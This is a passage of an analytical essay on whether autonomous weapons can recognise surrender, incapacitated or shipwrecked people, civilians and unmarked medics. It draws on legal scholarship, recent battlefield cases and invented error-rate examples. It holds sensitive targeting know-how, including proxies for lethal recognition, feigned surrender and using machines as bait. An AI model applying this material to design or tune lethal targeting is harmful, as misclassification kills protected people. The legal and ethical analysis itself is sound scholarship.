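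Raised hands are the best single sign of surrender, but a soldier with his hands up may be running because his own side is shooting at him. Lieutenant Colonel Petro Horbatenko, a Ukrainian officer, says in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering. If that is true, anyone who surrenders there has good reason to run, and a rule that requires him to stand still would fail to recognise his surrender. Ignoring whether he runs, however, would lead to some attackers being mistaken for surrendering soldiers, because a man waving his comrades forward or throwing a grenade also has his arms in the air.

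Even a sincere gesture of surrender may have no legal effect, so a recogniser could correctly identify a soldier's gesture and intention and still classify him wrongly under the law. Jasutis and colleagues describe a soldier who throws down his weapon and raises his arms fifty metres from an enemy position, in the middle of his unit's assault. In their view, he cannot reasonably expect the defenders to accept his surrender at that moment. The US manual requires that acceptance be feasible, and New Zealand's doctrine allows a force to make surrendering enemies wait for a lull.

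A white flag does not always signal surrender. The Dominican Republic's military manual treats it as one way for an enemy to surrender, but several states expressly reject that reading. Traditionally the flag means that its bearer wants to talk. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. According to Jasutis and colleagues, who call the incident disputed, one group of Argentines was apparently trying to surrender and another was not. A weapon that treated the flag as a surrender by everyone in the trench would have made the same mistake. If it relied on the flag alone, it would also miss soldiers who were trying to surrender but had nothing white to wave.

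A dropped weapon, unlike the flag, can be linked to one person, but it is weaker evidence that he is surrendering. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, quoted in the DCAF study, a surprised combatant may raise his arms in surrender "even though he may still be carrying weapons". A system that recognises surrender only when a rifle is dropped would fail to recognise his. It would also mistake soldiers for surrendering when they put a rifle down to pick up a rocket launcher, reload or drag a friend into cover.

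The conventions are clearer for vehicles, and Sparrow thinks machines might learn them. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. But if a hit has jammed the hatches and the turret, the crew can't do this, and a weapon that requires the full routine will miss the surrender. If the weapon accepts a halted tank as enough, it will often mistake fighting tanks for surrendering ones, because tanks also stop to aim. Surrender is even harder to recognize in aircraft. A pilot can radio his surrender, jettison his weapons and lower the landing gear, but Jasutis and colleagues found no accepted standard for how an aircrew should surrender.

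The proxies also depend on whose surrenders are in the training data. Suppose a militia's fighters surrender by sitting down and holding their rifles overhead by the barrel. A network trained on footage of regular armies would miss all of these surrenders because the fighters have not dropped their weapons. In another country, raised arms may mean something else, as when a crowd of fighters celebrates.

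Combining signs helps less than one might hope. The following figures are invented, and assume that the signs occur independently of one another:

| Sign | Share of surrendering soldiers who show it | Share of fighters who show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands raised | 90% | 2% |
| No weapon in hand | 70% | 10% |
| Standing still | 60% | 30% |
| All three | 37.8% | 0.06% |
| At least one | 98.8% | 38.3% |

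If the weapon spares only people who show all three signs, it almost never spares a fighter who isn't surrendering, but it misses 62% of surrenders. If it spares anyone who shows at least one sign, it misses about 1% of surrenders but spares 38% of fighters who aren't surrendering. Developers can choose a point in between, and a network that weighs the signs against each other will do better than either rule. They still have to decide how many surrendering people the weapon may shoot to avoid sparing one fighter, and Article 41 does not set a ratio.

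The table does not work at all for feigned surrender, because someone who wants to deceive the weapon will deliberately show all three signs, and every visible proxy will give a false alarm. The number of people who try this also depends on the weapon. Suppose 95 of every 100 soldiers who showed all three signs in trials were sincere. If the enemy learns that the weapon always spares such people, another 95 may start pretending. About half of the signals would then be false, even though the software has not changed.

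Human soldiers also face feigned surrenders and have sometimes responded brutally. In Iraq in 2003, Iraqis who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, and American soldiers became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not surrender in the expected way. In 2001 the chief of the Sri Lankan army said he had few prisoners because the Tamil Tigers mixed suicide bombers in with surrendering fighters, so his soldiers shot Tigers on sight. He had an obvious interest in that explanation. In both cases, though, the deception also harmed fighters who later tried to surrender sincerely. An army that tunes its weapon to resist feigned surrenders will shift the risk onto people whose surrender is real.

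### How reliable is reliable enough?

Since no proxy is free of errors, somebody has to say how many are acceptable. Sparrow sets out three possible standards.

The lowest standard, the empirical standard of human warfighters, requires a robot to recognise surrender about as well as real soldiers do in the field, including those who are frightened, careless or vengeful. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended a standard of this kind for targeting in general. It suits anyone who justifies the laws of war by their results, because a robot that meets it and replaces soldiers in the same role will kill no more surrendering people than they would have.

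Under the reasonable expectation standard, a robot must perform as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. Armies already expect this effort of their troops, even if the troops often fall short. Sparrow defends the standard by arguing that sending a robot does not reduce what an army owes to people who have surrendered.

The highest standard is perfection, or close to it, since nobody can prove that a machine will never fail. Soldiers must never attack someone who has surrendered, but we excuse their honest mistakes because human senses and attention are limited. Machines have no such obvious limit, so one might require them to follow the rule without exception. Sparrow calls this the most contentious of the three standards but thinks a case can be made for it. But an army might then have to reject a weapon that makes one mistake in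 a hundred and instead send soldiers who make ten.

He does not choose between them. Even the lowest standard may be hard to apply, because it requires knowing how often human soldiers fail to recognise a surrender. Buchan found few reported surrenders in fighting that had raised legal difficulties. People killed while surrendering cannot report it, and the soldiers who shot them may not have noticed or may prefer not to say. A developer who claims that a weapon recognises surrender better than soldiers do would therefore have very little to compare it with.

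An error rate also means little without knowing how often the weapon will meet people who have surrendered. Let N be the number of enemy units it encounters, s the share of them that have surrendered and m the share of surrenders it misses. The expected number of attacks on surrendered units is then

E = N × s × m

Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from weapons on a "long leash". A torpedo fired at one ship is on a tight leash. A heavy torpedo may run for forty minutes, but the ship is unlikely to surrender in that time. With N = 1 and s = 0.001, even a torpedo that cannot recognise surrender (m = 1) gives E = 0.001. If it hits a ship that surrendered after launch, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy and not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked the target. A drone that roams a collapsing front for a month is on a long leash. It might meet 200 units, of which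 5% have surrendered, and with a miss rate of only 10% it would attack one surrendered unit on average.

In the second case, no human has looked at the particular people the drone attacks. Sparrow asks whether a favourable estimate before launch is enough if the duty to take precautions is owed to each of those people individually. He also asks whether sending such a weapon comes close to ordering that there be no survivors. That depends on whether the ban on such orders only forbids deliberately denying the chance to surrender or also requires armies to safeguard it. He says he remains conflicted. He examines four workarounds, including human approval and radio beacons to signal surrender, and finds that none solves the problem without tight limits on where the weapons can be used.

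### Surrenders to machines with people at the controls

Soldiers have surrendered to machines several times. In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti island of Failaka waved white cloth at an unarmed Pioneer drone that the battleship USS *Wisconsin* was using to direct its guns. The drone's crew saw the surrender on a screen aboard the ship, and American forces later collected prisoners from the island.

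On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv Oblast had surrendered to its ground robots. In *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, Hubina (2025) reported this as a first in history. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* relays the brigade's account. Small aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked a fortified position that had withstood two earlier assaults. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw the message through a drone's camera and stopped the attack.

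Aerial drones then led the two survivors to the Ukrainian lines. The men became prisoners there, according to the brigade's statement in Gwara Media's *Ukrainian brigade conducts assault operation, takes Russian troops prisoner*. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that Ukrainian infantry entered the treeline only after the surrender. So people watched throughout and took custody of the men, although for part of the way the only guards in sight were machines.

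The details come almost entirely from the unit that carried out the attack, and they don't quite agree. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that his men took the position "without a single shot being fired". Unless he was not counting explosives, this is hard to reconcile with a wrecked dugout and two "surviving" soldiers. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko for CNN, describes a pilot steering the machines from miles away and calls the claim of a historic first hard to corroborate. President Zelensky later said that unmanned systems alone had captured a position. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, he did not specify the operation, and one by a different brigade would also fit.

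The message on cardboard was not one of the usual signs of surrender, and a recogniser trained on raised hands and white flags would probably have missed it. Current AI models can read handwriting in photographs, so reading the words need not be the obstacle. The developers would have had to anticipate that writing could be a reason to stop, and decide what the weapon should do about men who had asked to surrender but were still inside a dugout with their rifles. A drone pilot could decide that on the spot. Pilots may also have an incentive to look for such signs, since Ukraine awards its units points for prisoners. Zinkevych wants humans to make the final decision, and doubts that an AI could be trusted to tell friend from foe.

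A much larger surrender followed in September 2026, during a Ukrainian offensive in the Donbas called Operation Vivaldi. Ukraine claims it took more than 250 prisoners. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukrainian forces dropped robots armed with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. In Censor.NET's *Operation ’Vivaldi’* (2026), the army's commander says it also converted old BTR-60 troop carriers into robotic bombs and used them against the strongest fortifications.

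The 250 men in these reports do not appear to have surrendered to robots. Horbatenko, chief of staff of the corps that ran the operation, told NV that the Russians gave up because they were completely surrounded and had no food or water, and that whole units came out together with their officers in an organised way. His account doesn't mention anyone surrendering to a machine, and the corps's video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding a long line of prisoners. CNN could not verify the video or the claims. It is also unclear when the 250 were captured. NV attributes them to the third phase of the operation, while a corps statement in Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi* attributes them to all three.

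None of these machines decided for itself whether a surrender was genuine, but the cases show that soldiers will try to surrender to a machine if they believe someone is watching through it. Some writers argue that nobody can surrender unless a unit is present to take control of him, which would make surrender to an autonomous weapon impossible. Sparrow rejects this as an excuse for machines that cannot accept surrender, and adds that, if the claim were true, it would rule out using these weapons with little human control. The cases also weaken the argument, since the drones in Kharkiv Oblast could not detain anyone themselves but led two men to people who could.

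### Soldiers too badly hurt to signal

The two Russians could communicate in writing, but a soldier knocked unconscious by a blast cannot communicate at all. From above, a drone can detect only his movement, posture and heat.

Stillness, the obvious proxy for incapacity, gives false alarms for soldiers who are asleep, hiding in a ditch or playing dead. The sleeping soldier is the hardest case because he really is unconscious and unable to defend himself. Umbrello and Wood observe that the law protects a combatant whom the fighting has rendered unconscious, but not one asleep in his barracks. Both may lie in the same position, at the same temperature, with their eyes shut, so a weapon cannot distinguish them by these signs.

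Looking for stillness also misses wounded men who move. In the corps's video from Operation Vivaldi, Russian prisoners said that nobody evacuated their wounded, who could survive only by crawling to a collection point. A man dragging himself on his elbows may be unable to defend himself, but he moves much like a soldier stalking an enemy position. His legal position could also be disputed, on the grounds that crawling back to his own side is an attempt to escape.

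Posture separates some of these cases. A soldier who has fallen with a leg bent under him does not look asleep, but a wounded soldier may look asleep once medics or comrades have straightened his limbs and covered him. A soldier playing dead can also copy the bent leg. He remains a lawful target if he does this only to survive, but commits perfidy if he does it to lure an enemy close and kill him.

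Thermal cameras help less than they seem to in identifying wounded combatants. They can find a person in the dark, but they measure surface temperature, which is a poor guide to what is wrong with him. A wounded man under a blanket can look colder than a healthy one in a thin shirt, and a body stays warm for hours after death. A low reading might come from blood loss, wet clothing or a soldier deliberately hiding under an insulating sheet. A weapon that classified anyone cold and still as incapacitated would spare the hiding soldier and might attack a feverish casualty.

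The formula for the lorries applies here with different letters. Let W be the number of motionless soldiers who are incapacitated, and F the number who are asleep, hiding or pretending. Then

P(protected | motionless) = W / (W + F)

Behind the lines at four in the morning, a drone might find 2 incapacitated men and 98 sleepers, so the probability that any one of them is incapacitated is 0.02. Around a vehicle that another drone hit a minute earlier, it might find 8 incapacitated men and 2 in hiding, so the probability is 0.8. The men look alike in both places but the events before differ, which suggests that the sequence of events is a better cue than any snapshot. If a weapon's sensors recorded a man running, an explosion beside him and his fall, that is good evidence that he is hurt. A weapon that arrives five minutes later lacks this evidence unless another machine passes on the recording.

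Even with the recording, someone would have to label it correctly. A labeler can see that a man fell and stopped moving, but only a medic who later reached him would know whether he had been unconscious or lying still out of fear. Armies seldom reach the enemy's wounded in time to find out, and medics' notes are not linked to drone footage.

### "In the power" of a machine

In the cases so far, the right label has depended on the soldier, even when it was hard to determine. Umbrello and Wood argue that it also depends on who is attacking him. They start from the first condition of Article 41, that the person is in the power of an adverse party, and from the ICRC commentary's remark that a defenceless adversary is hors de combat "whether or not he has laid down ...".

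Umbrello and Wood's main example is set in the 1991 Gulf War. A Coalition tank brigade, far from any other friendly troops or civilians, meets a platoon of Iraqi foot soldiers with rifles. The tank crews can see that the Iraqis have no weapon that could damage a tank, and they see no radio the Iraqis could use to call for help. The Iraqis are healthy and have not offered to surrender, but Umbrello and Wood hold that they are out of combat because nothing they do can affect the tanks. On their view, the crews may drive past the Iraqis, disarm them or take them prisoner, but may not simply open fire. The Iraqis lose this protection if they refuse an order to throw down their rifles.

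In a second version, Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks. The Iraqis are even more outgunned, but they can now kill someone, so the tanks are allowed to attack them. Umbrello and Wood infer that protection depends on being powerless to harm the enemy, which is narrower than being defenceless.

They then replace the tanks with an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to kill an insurgent leader. The drone flies over a heavily armed company in the hills that cannot hit it, so the company is arguably hors de combat. If US Navy SEALs are driving to the same target with the drone overhead for support, the company can ambush them and is therefore a lawful target. A change of mission can have a similar effect. While an army is fighting its way into a city, it can treat all enemy fighters as still in combat, because even those who cannot hurt its troops may hurt civilians. Once it holds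 the city, many more of them are in its power.

The network described earlier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given a recording. If Umbrello and Wood are right, a recording of the company in the hills has no correct label by itself. The developers would need p(y | x, a, m), where a is the attacking force and its vulnerabilities and m is the mission. Each recording would need a separate label for each combination of a and m, and the weapon would need current information about friendly troops it cannot see. Umbrello and Wood do not claim that present systems can make these judgments. They conclude that no single standard will work even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to change its targeting rules as the situation changes.

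They raise several objections themselves. One is that armies constantly try to attack enemies who cannot hit back, which is the purpose of artillery and air strikes. They answer that aircraft supporting ground troops attack people who threaten those troops, so the targets are defenceless but not powerless. This answer covers many air strikes but not all. A train carrying tanks and their crews towards a distant front is harmless for the moment and cannot stop a bomber, yet everyone agrees that the enemy may bomb it. They concede that they have no direct response to this case. Instead, they point to the sleeping and the unconscious soldier as proof that the category was never fully coherent, and argue that the train would be out of combat if the army had destroyed every bridge between it and the front.

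Umbrello and Wood's reply about the bridges creates a problem for their main example. If the train is a lawful target because its crews will fight next week, the Iraqi platoon should be one too, because it may meet Coalition infantry tomorrow. They require attackers to be fairly certain that the enemy is powerless, but few commanders could be that certain about the next day. Their theory would also give armies odd incentives. An army could regain its freedom to fire by sending one vulnerable soldier along with its tanks, or by building drones flimsy enough to be shot down with a rifle.

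The more usual view is that soldiers may attack enemy combatants wherever they find them, unless those combatants have been captured, have surrendered or are incapacitated. Umbrello and Wood accept that people can reasonably disagree, and even that the Iraqis in their example need not count as hors de combat. Their argument is weak as an account of what armies now regard as binding. A more modest version is persuasive, namely that nobody can decide whether a person is in an enemy's power by looking at that person alone. The two Russians walking between drones in Kharkiv Oblast had no guard within reach, but the pilots could have killed them at any moment, so it would be strange to say that they were not yet in Ukraine's power.

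### The shipwrecked

The customary rule protects people whom shipwreck has left defenceless, and like the wounded, they need not signal anything. In one respect, a sensor can identify them more easily than the wounded, because a person clinging to wreckage in open water has few other reasons to be there. Proxies are less reliable when the same behaviour can have different purposes. A submarine crew that takes to the boats under a white flag is surrendering, according to Sparrow, while marines in similar boats may be starting a raid. Survivors who climb back onto a damaged vessel may be trying to stay afloat or to get it moving again.

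That last question became a public dispute after 2 September 2025, when US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. The first strike left two survivors on the wreckage, and a second killed them. The White House later confirmed the second strike and said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it within his authority. People chose both strikes, and they had video of the scene. Two members of Congress who later watched that video would have given it opposite labels. The Democrat Jim Himes saw two people in distress with no means of getting away, and the Republican Tom Cotton saw two men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so they could carry on.

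The administration said the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many lawyers disagree. If they are right, the men were criminal suspects, and the law of war could not justify even the first strike.

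## Civilians and medical workers who look like military targets

The two members of Congress who watched the boat video disagreed about what the survivors were doing with the wreck. Whether an attacker must spare a civilian, or a civilian's lorry, also usually depends on what the person is doing or what someone is using the lorry for. A target signature records only how things look, sound and move. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, a chapter on military AI, notes that developers have to turn qualitative judgements into quantities, which requires clearer parameters than the law of targeting contains.

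### Which military objectives can a sensor recognise?

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. In *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons, Joshua Hughes (2020) argues that developers can program a weapon to recognise things that are military by nature, such as warships and fighter aircraft. He thinks a commander has to judge location, purpose and use in the circumstances of the moment.

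An object qualifies as a military target by location if, for example, it blocks the field of fire towards another target, or stands on ground that an army must seize or keep from the enemy. A sensor can locate a farmhouse to within a metre, but it cannot detect that the location matters because a battalion plans to attack past it.

"Use" means an object's present function, which a sensor can sometimes observe. If soldiers keep carrying their kit in and out of a hotel, they are probably using it as a barracks. But a factory that makes food tins and one that makes shell cases may look the same from above. "Purpose" means intended future use, so there may be nothing to observe yet. If the army plans to move into the hotel next week, the evidence is in orders, contracts and phone calls.

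Even an object's nature can be hard to judge from its appearance. Hughes points out that a warship converted into a hospital ship keeps its shape, so a weapon that relies on shape would attack it unlawfully. He expects most civilian objects to be safe because the weapon treats anything it does not recognise as a target as a non-target, which programmers call the closed-world assumption. That protects a school bus, but not a civilian vehicle that closely resembles an entry in the target database.

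### A farmer in an army lorry

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare how well soldiers and machines might follow the law. One of their examples is a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian rather than military, and that it carries building supplies rather than, say, ammunition.

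This list works well if civilian and military trucks look different. Suppose instead that a farmer is driving an army-surplus lorry, still painted olive green, eight kilometres behind the front. He has tied a canvas sheet over the load. Several further facts would help to settle whether the enemy may attack the lorry:

| Fact | How someone could find out | Could it become a training label? |
| --- | --- | --- |
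| Who owns the lorry | Sale records and the number plate | Yes, if someone matches the records to the footage |
| What is under the canvas | A search, or a view of the loading | Only for lorries that someone has searched or seen loading |
| Where it unloads | Following it for the whole journey | Yes, afterwards |
| Whether the army has hired or requisitioned it | Contracts or intercepted calls | Rarely |
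| Whether the army will take it over tomorrow | The enemy's plans | Almost never |
| Whether destroying it now offers a definite military advantage | Knowledge of the battle | No, because the answer changes with the battle |

Ownership is probably the easiest of these to label, but it isn't enough, because a farmer can carry shells in his own lorry. The place of unloading is more informative. If the lorry unloads at an artillery position, a labeller can mark the whole journey as military supply. A network trained on many such journeys might learn to tell supply runs from market runs by their stops, detours and accompanying vehicles. In use, though, the weapon would have to classify the lorry before it arrived, without the evidence that made the training label reliable, because a strike after unloading would be too late to stop the shells reaching the guns.

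The presumption in favour of civilian objects may not help the farmer either. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and an attacker could argue that an army lorry is not one, even though this lorry has carried only potatoes for ten years. The farmer himself is still presumed to be a civilian.

Writers who propose a numerical limit on doubt usually apply it to recognition. Hughes cites Tetyana Krupiy's proposal that autonomous weapons should recognise military objectives with 99.9% accuracy, and others who would accept the standard of a reasonable human in the same position. He suggests that the lawyers who review a weapon set a minimum, which commanders can then raise. A limit on recognition errors would not protect the farmer, because a weapon that identifies his vehicle as an army lorry is correct.

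### Soldiers on motorcycles

The reverse problem is that soldiers may travel in vehicles that no target database lists. The philosopher Nathan Wood notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. He adds that an army that does this regularly has a duty to mark the vehicles. An assault unit has a reason not to, because the marks would also help the enemy find it.

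A developer might respond by retraining the weapon to recognise soldiers on motorcycles. Suppose 1,000 motorcycles use a district's roads in a day and soldiers ride 40 of them. The retrained weapon picks out 80% of the soldiers' motorcycles by cues such as helmets, large packs and speed across open fields. It also picks out 5% of the civilians' motorcycles, because some civilians wear helmets and cut across fields. The weapon would attack 32 soldiers' motorcycles and 48 civilians' motorcycles, so 60% of its attacks would be wrong. To get that below 10% while still finding the same 32 soldiers, it could pick out no more than 3 of the 960 civilian motorcycles, a false alarm rate of about 0.3%. These figures are invented, and the real ones would vary by region with the local traffic. But wherever civilians greatly outnumber soldiers, even a small error rate on civilians means that a large share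 of the attacks would be on civilians.

Before the retraining, the weapon ignored all 1,000 motorcycles. It missed 40 military ones, but no civilian motorcyclist had anything to fear from it.

The training footage is likely to make this worse. Armies keep and label recordings of the vehicles their drone pilots attacked, and in most of these the pilot believed the riders were soldiers. Few armies have a reason to record and label ordinary people riding to work. A network trained on strike footage could therefore score almost perfectly by treating every motorcycle near the front as hostile. If motorcycles become dangerous, enemy soldiers can also switch vehicles again, to family cars and then to delivery vans, and each retraining would make more civilian traffic match the target signature.

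### Taking part in hostilities, and stopping

Civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this phrase sets three conditions for an act to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side in the conflict against the other. Several military lawyers dispute the limits the guidance sets, and Hughes calls the threshold a legal grey area.

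In one of the guidance's examples, a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port is not taking a direct part in hostilities, but if he drives it to a gun position at the front, he almost certainly is. A camera may record the same man, lorry and load on both trips. The enemy may attack the lorry on either trip, because the ammunition makes it a military objective, but on the trip to the port the driver is still a civilian whose death the attacker must take into account.

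Participation also has a beginning and an end. Suppose a shopkeeper agrees to bury a bomb under a road. At nine in the evening he is selling rice, at eleven he collects the bomb, at midnight he buries it, and by one he is in bed. The guidance counts preparation for a particular act, and the journeys there and back, as part of the act. So the enemy may attack him from roughly eleven until he gets home, but not while he is selling rice or sleeping. If he were a member of an armed group with a continuous fighting role, the enemy could also attack him while he slept.

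A label for this has to describe a stretch of time. Let t₀ be the moment the act begins and t₁ the moment it ends. If a drone recognises the act at time t and its missile arrives after a delay of δ, the attack is lawful on this ground only if

t₀ ≤ t + δ ≤ t₁

A drone circling overhead might have a δ of thirty seconds. One that has to fly in after another machine reports might take forty minutes, and it could then kill the shopkeeper at home on evidence that was correct when the first machine recorded it. To train a system to stay within these limits, labellers would need whole recordings with the start and end of each act marked. They would also need to know what the man was burying, because farmers dig beside roads too.

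Hughes thinks a weapon could recognise a few acts, such as planting a roadside bomb or handling explosives in a combat zone, as participation in hostilities because a civilian would have no other reason to do them. He would still leave the choice of cues to the commander, since "handling explosives" would be a useless cue near a legitimate munitions factory.

For wars in which fighters wear no uniform, Wood proposes a more cautious rule. The weapon should treat each person as a civilian until it recognises that the person is armed and is using those arms in a hostile way, for instance by pointing them at friendly troops. He admits that this misses lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who carry supplies to fighters, all of whom may be participating in hostilities. An advantage of this proxy is that most of its errors spare people. It also suits a machine, which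 can wait because nobody dies if the enemy fires first and hits it.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further and suggested using a machine as bait, so that fighters identify themselves by shooting at it. Hughes sees nothing unlawful in this. But in discussing self-defence, he mentions a farmer who attacks soldiers to protect his crops, a motive unrelated to the war. A shepherd who shoots at a drone because it is scattering his sheep would be in much the same position, but this method could identify him as a fighter.

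### Three human errors

People also misjudge use and conduct, sometimes after watching for hours. Trabucco and Heller describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of people in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The people were women and girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers assumed they were men because they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, and mistook the metal sickles for guns. Believing that an attack was imminent, the soldiers killed one woman and wounded four girls aged six to seventeen.

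On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid charity, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. American forces had intelligence that attackers would use a white Corolla, and they followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They linked one of his stops to Islamic State and believed that the water containers he and his colleagues loaded held explosives.

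The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but the people watching missed the child. Said's recommendations included having a separate team challenge the prevailing interpretation before such strikes.

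On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones struck three cars belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli army. According to the army's inquiry, the drone operators had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks the cars were escorting, and officers concluded that Hamas fighters had got into the cars. An operator mistook a bag for a rifle. The officers who approved the strikes did not know the details of the coordinated plan, and the charity's logos on the car roofs did not show up on the drone's camera at night. The army dismissed two officers and said the strikes had seriously violated its procedures. Mark Binskin, a retired Australian defence chief who reviewed the case for his government, thought armed local guards travelling with the convoy had probably given the impression that Hamas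 was present.

In all three cases, the attackers saw real objects and movements but misinterpreted them. More observation did not save the people in the Corolla, because the analysts took each new stop and container as confirmation of what they already believed. The information that would have saved the aid workers was in a plan the army already had, and no camera could have supplied it.

Trabucco and Heller argue that machines may eventually make fewer such mistakes than people. They report that American fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Research also suggests that soldiers tend to identify unknown vehicles as hostile, and that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Machines do not tire or fear for their lives. These advantages might have helped the women and girls cutting grass, but they matter less for Kabul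 and Gaza, where the people who chose the targets were watching screens and were not under fire.

A machine would probably also be biased toward finding an enemy, as soldiers are. In standard training, a network's scores reflect how common each label was in the examples. If 90% of the cars in its training footage were hostile, it will tend to give an ambiguous car a high hostile score. Analysts' mistakes can also enter the labels. For nearly three weeks, the US military described the Kabul strike as an attack on Islamic State, and it retracted the claim only after reporters had traced who Ahmadi was. A developer who trained a network on the strike log during those weeks would have taught it that loading water containers into a car is a hostile act.

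### Ambulances without a red cross

An unmarked van carrying wounded soldiers to hospital is still a medical vehicle, and the enemy may not attack it while it does only that work. A red cross makes this legal protection visible but does not create it. In Ukraine, medics have repeatedly told reporters that they cover or remove the emblem because they believe Russian forces aim at it. Outsiders can rarely establish what a particular Russian gunner intended.

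Hughes suggests putting the emblem on a no-strike list that a commander can load into the weapon. That would work for medics who still display it. But an unmarked evacuation vehicle might be a civilian pickup painted green, driving fast away from the front on the same track that assault troops use. If every ambulance in the training examples has a red cross, the network can identify them by the cross alone and may not learn other signs, such as stretchers. Crews would then have to choose between showing the emblem, which could draw attacks from people who target medics, and hiding it, which could keep the weapon from recognizing them as protected. An emblem that only machines can read might make that choice easier, provided that the enemy could not use it to find ambulances.

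Medics on foot are even harder to identify. They usually wear the same or nearly the same uniform as the soldiers around them, and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Hughes notes that the only difference may be altered epaulettes, which a drone would struggle to see from a distance. Where medics are likely to be present, he would either have a person supervise the weapon or call off the attack. If the attack is imperative, he would count medics among the people whose expected deaths the commander must weigh.

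An army knows which of its own unmarked vans are ambulances, so it could get good training labels by recording them from above as crews load stretchers and drive to known hospitals. A network trained on those recordings might recognise the enemy's ambulances if the enemy works in a similar way. Even then, some vans would carry ammunition to the front and bring wounded soldiers back, and their legal status would be different in each direction.

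### Hughes's case against learned target recognition

A year before his thesis, Hughes argued in *The Law of Armed Conflict Issues Created by Programming Automatic Target Recognition* (2019) that fully autonomous weapons should not rely on deep learning to recognise targets. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers and is the usual way to build a modern recogniser. Hughes accepted that such a network could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, but saw a significant risk of unlawful attacks outside them.

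One of Hughes's reasons is that these networks do not understand context. The characteristics they learn from pictures do not carry over easily to an abstract idea such as military advantage. Another reason is that people can hardly follow how a network reaches its output, so it may appear to work as intended while relying on the wrong characteristics. In his view, reviewers cannot meet their legal duty to assess a weapon properly, and commanders cannot meet theirs to take proper precautions with it, if they do not know what it responds to. High test scores add to the danger by encouraging people to trust the machine too readily. He would drop his objection if developers could build systems that understood the context of targeting decisions and could explain how they reached their outputs.

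Parts of this are out of date. In 2019 he said that the methods for moving a network from one environment to another were suitable only for simple data, but developers now routinely adapt large pretrained models to new tasks. Current models can also describe a street scene in some detail, including that a lorry is parked outside a market. His worry that a network may rely on the wrong features without anyone noticing has held up better. A recent example is the robot arm that registered an object's new position but still reached for the old one.

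But neither understanding nor explanation would be enough to protect the farmer. His load is hidden under the canvas, so even a system that understood everything in the picture could not identify it. A truthful explanation of the system's choice might be "olive paint, six axle ends, canvas cover". An officer who read that before the strike would at least see that the weapon had no evidence about the load, and could look for some, but with a fully autonomous weapon nobody would read it in time.

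Hughes's thesis is more permissive than the earlier chapter. He concludes that existing law can regulate autonomous weapons in most cases, as long as people make the decisions that require qualitative judgement. If intelligence cannot show beforehand that an object has become a military objective, and nobody can supervise the weapon during the attack, in his view the commander should use other means or not attack.

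### Wood's reply, and six hours over a road

Wood thinks the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians falls on the people who attack, not on their weapons. Critics often claim that autonomous weapons cannot respect the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell the two apart. Wood thinks these critics misread the principle, since rifles and bombs do not distinguish between anyone. A weapon's weaknesses only limit where and when attackers may use it. If an anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks, sending it to a building site may be unlawful, but sending it to an empty plain is not.

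His main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there, and he assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons moderately well. The drone is likely to shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

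One might object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally while the drone singles them out. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and makes no choices. It carries out a process that the attacker started and directed at a military objective. Since the drone is expected to kill fewer civilians, he concludes that the law would normally require the attacker to use it instead of the bomb.

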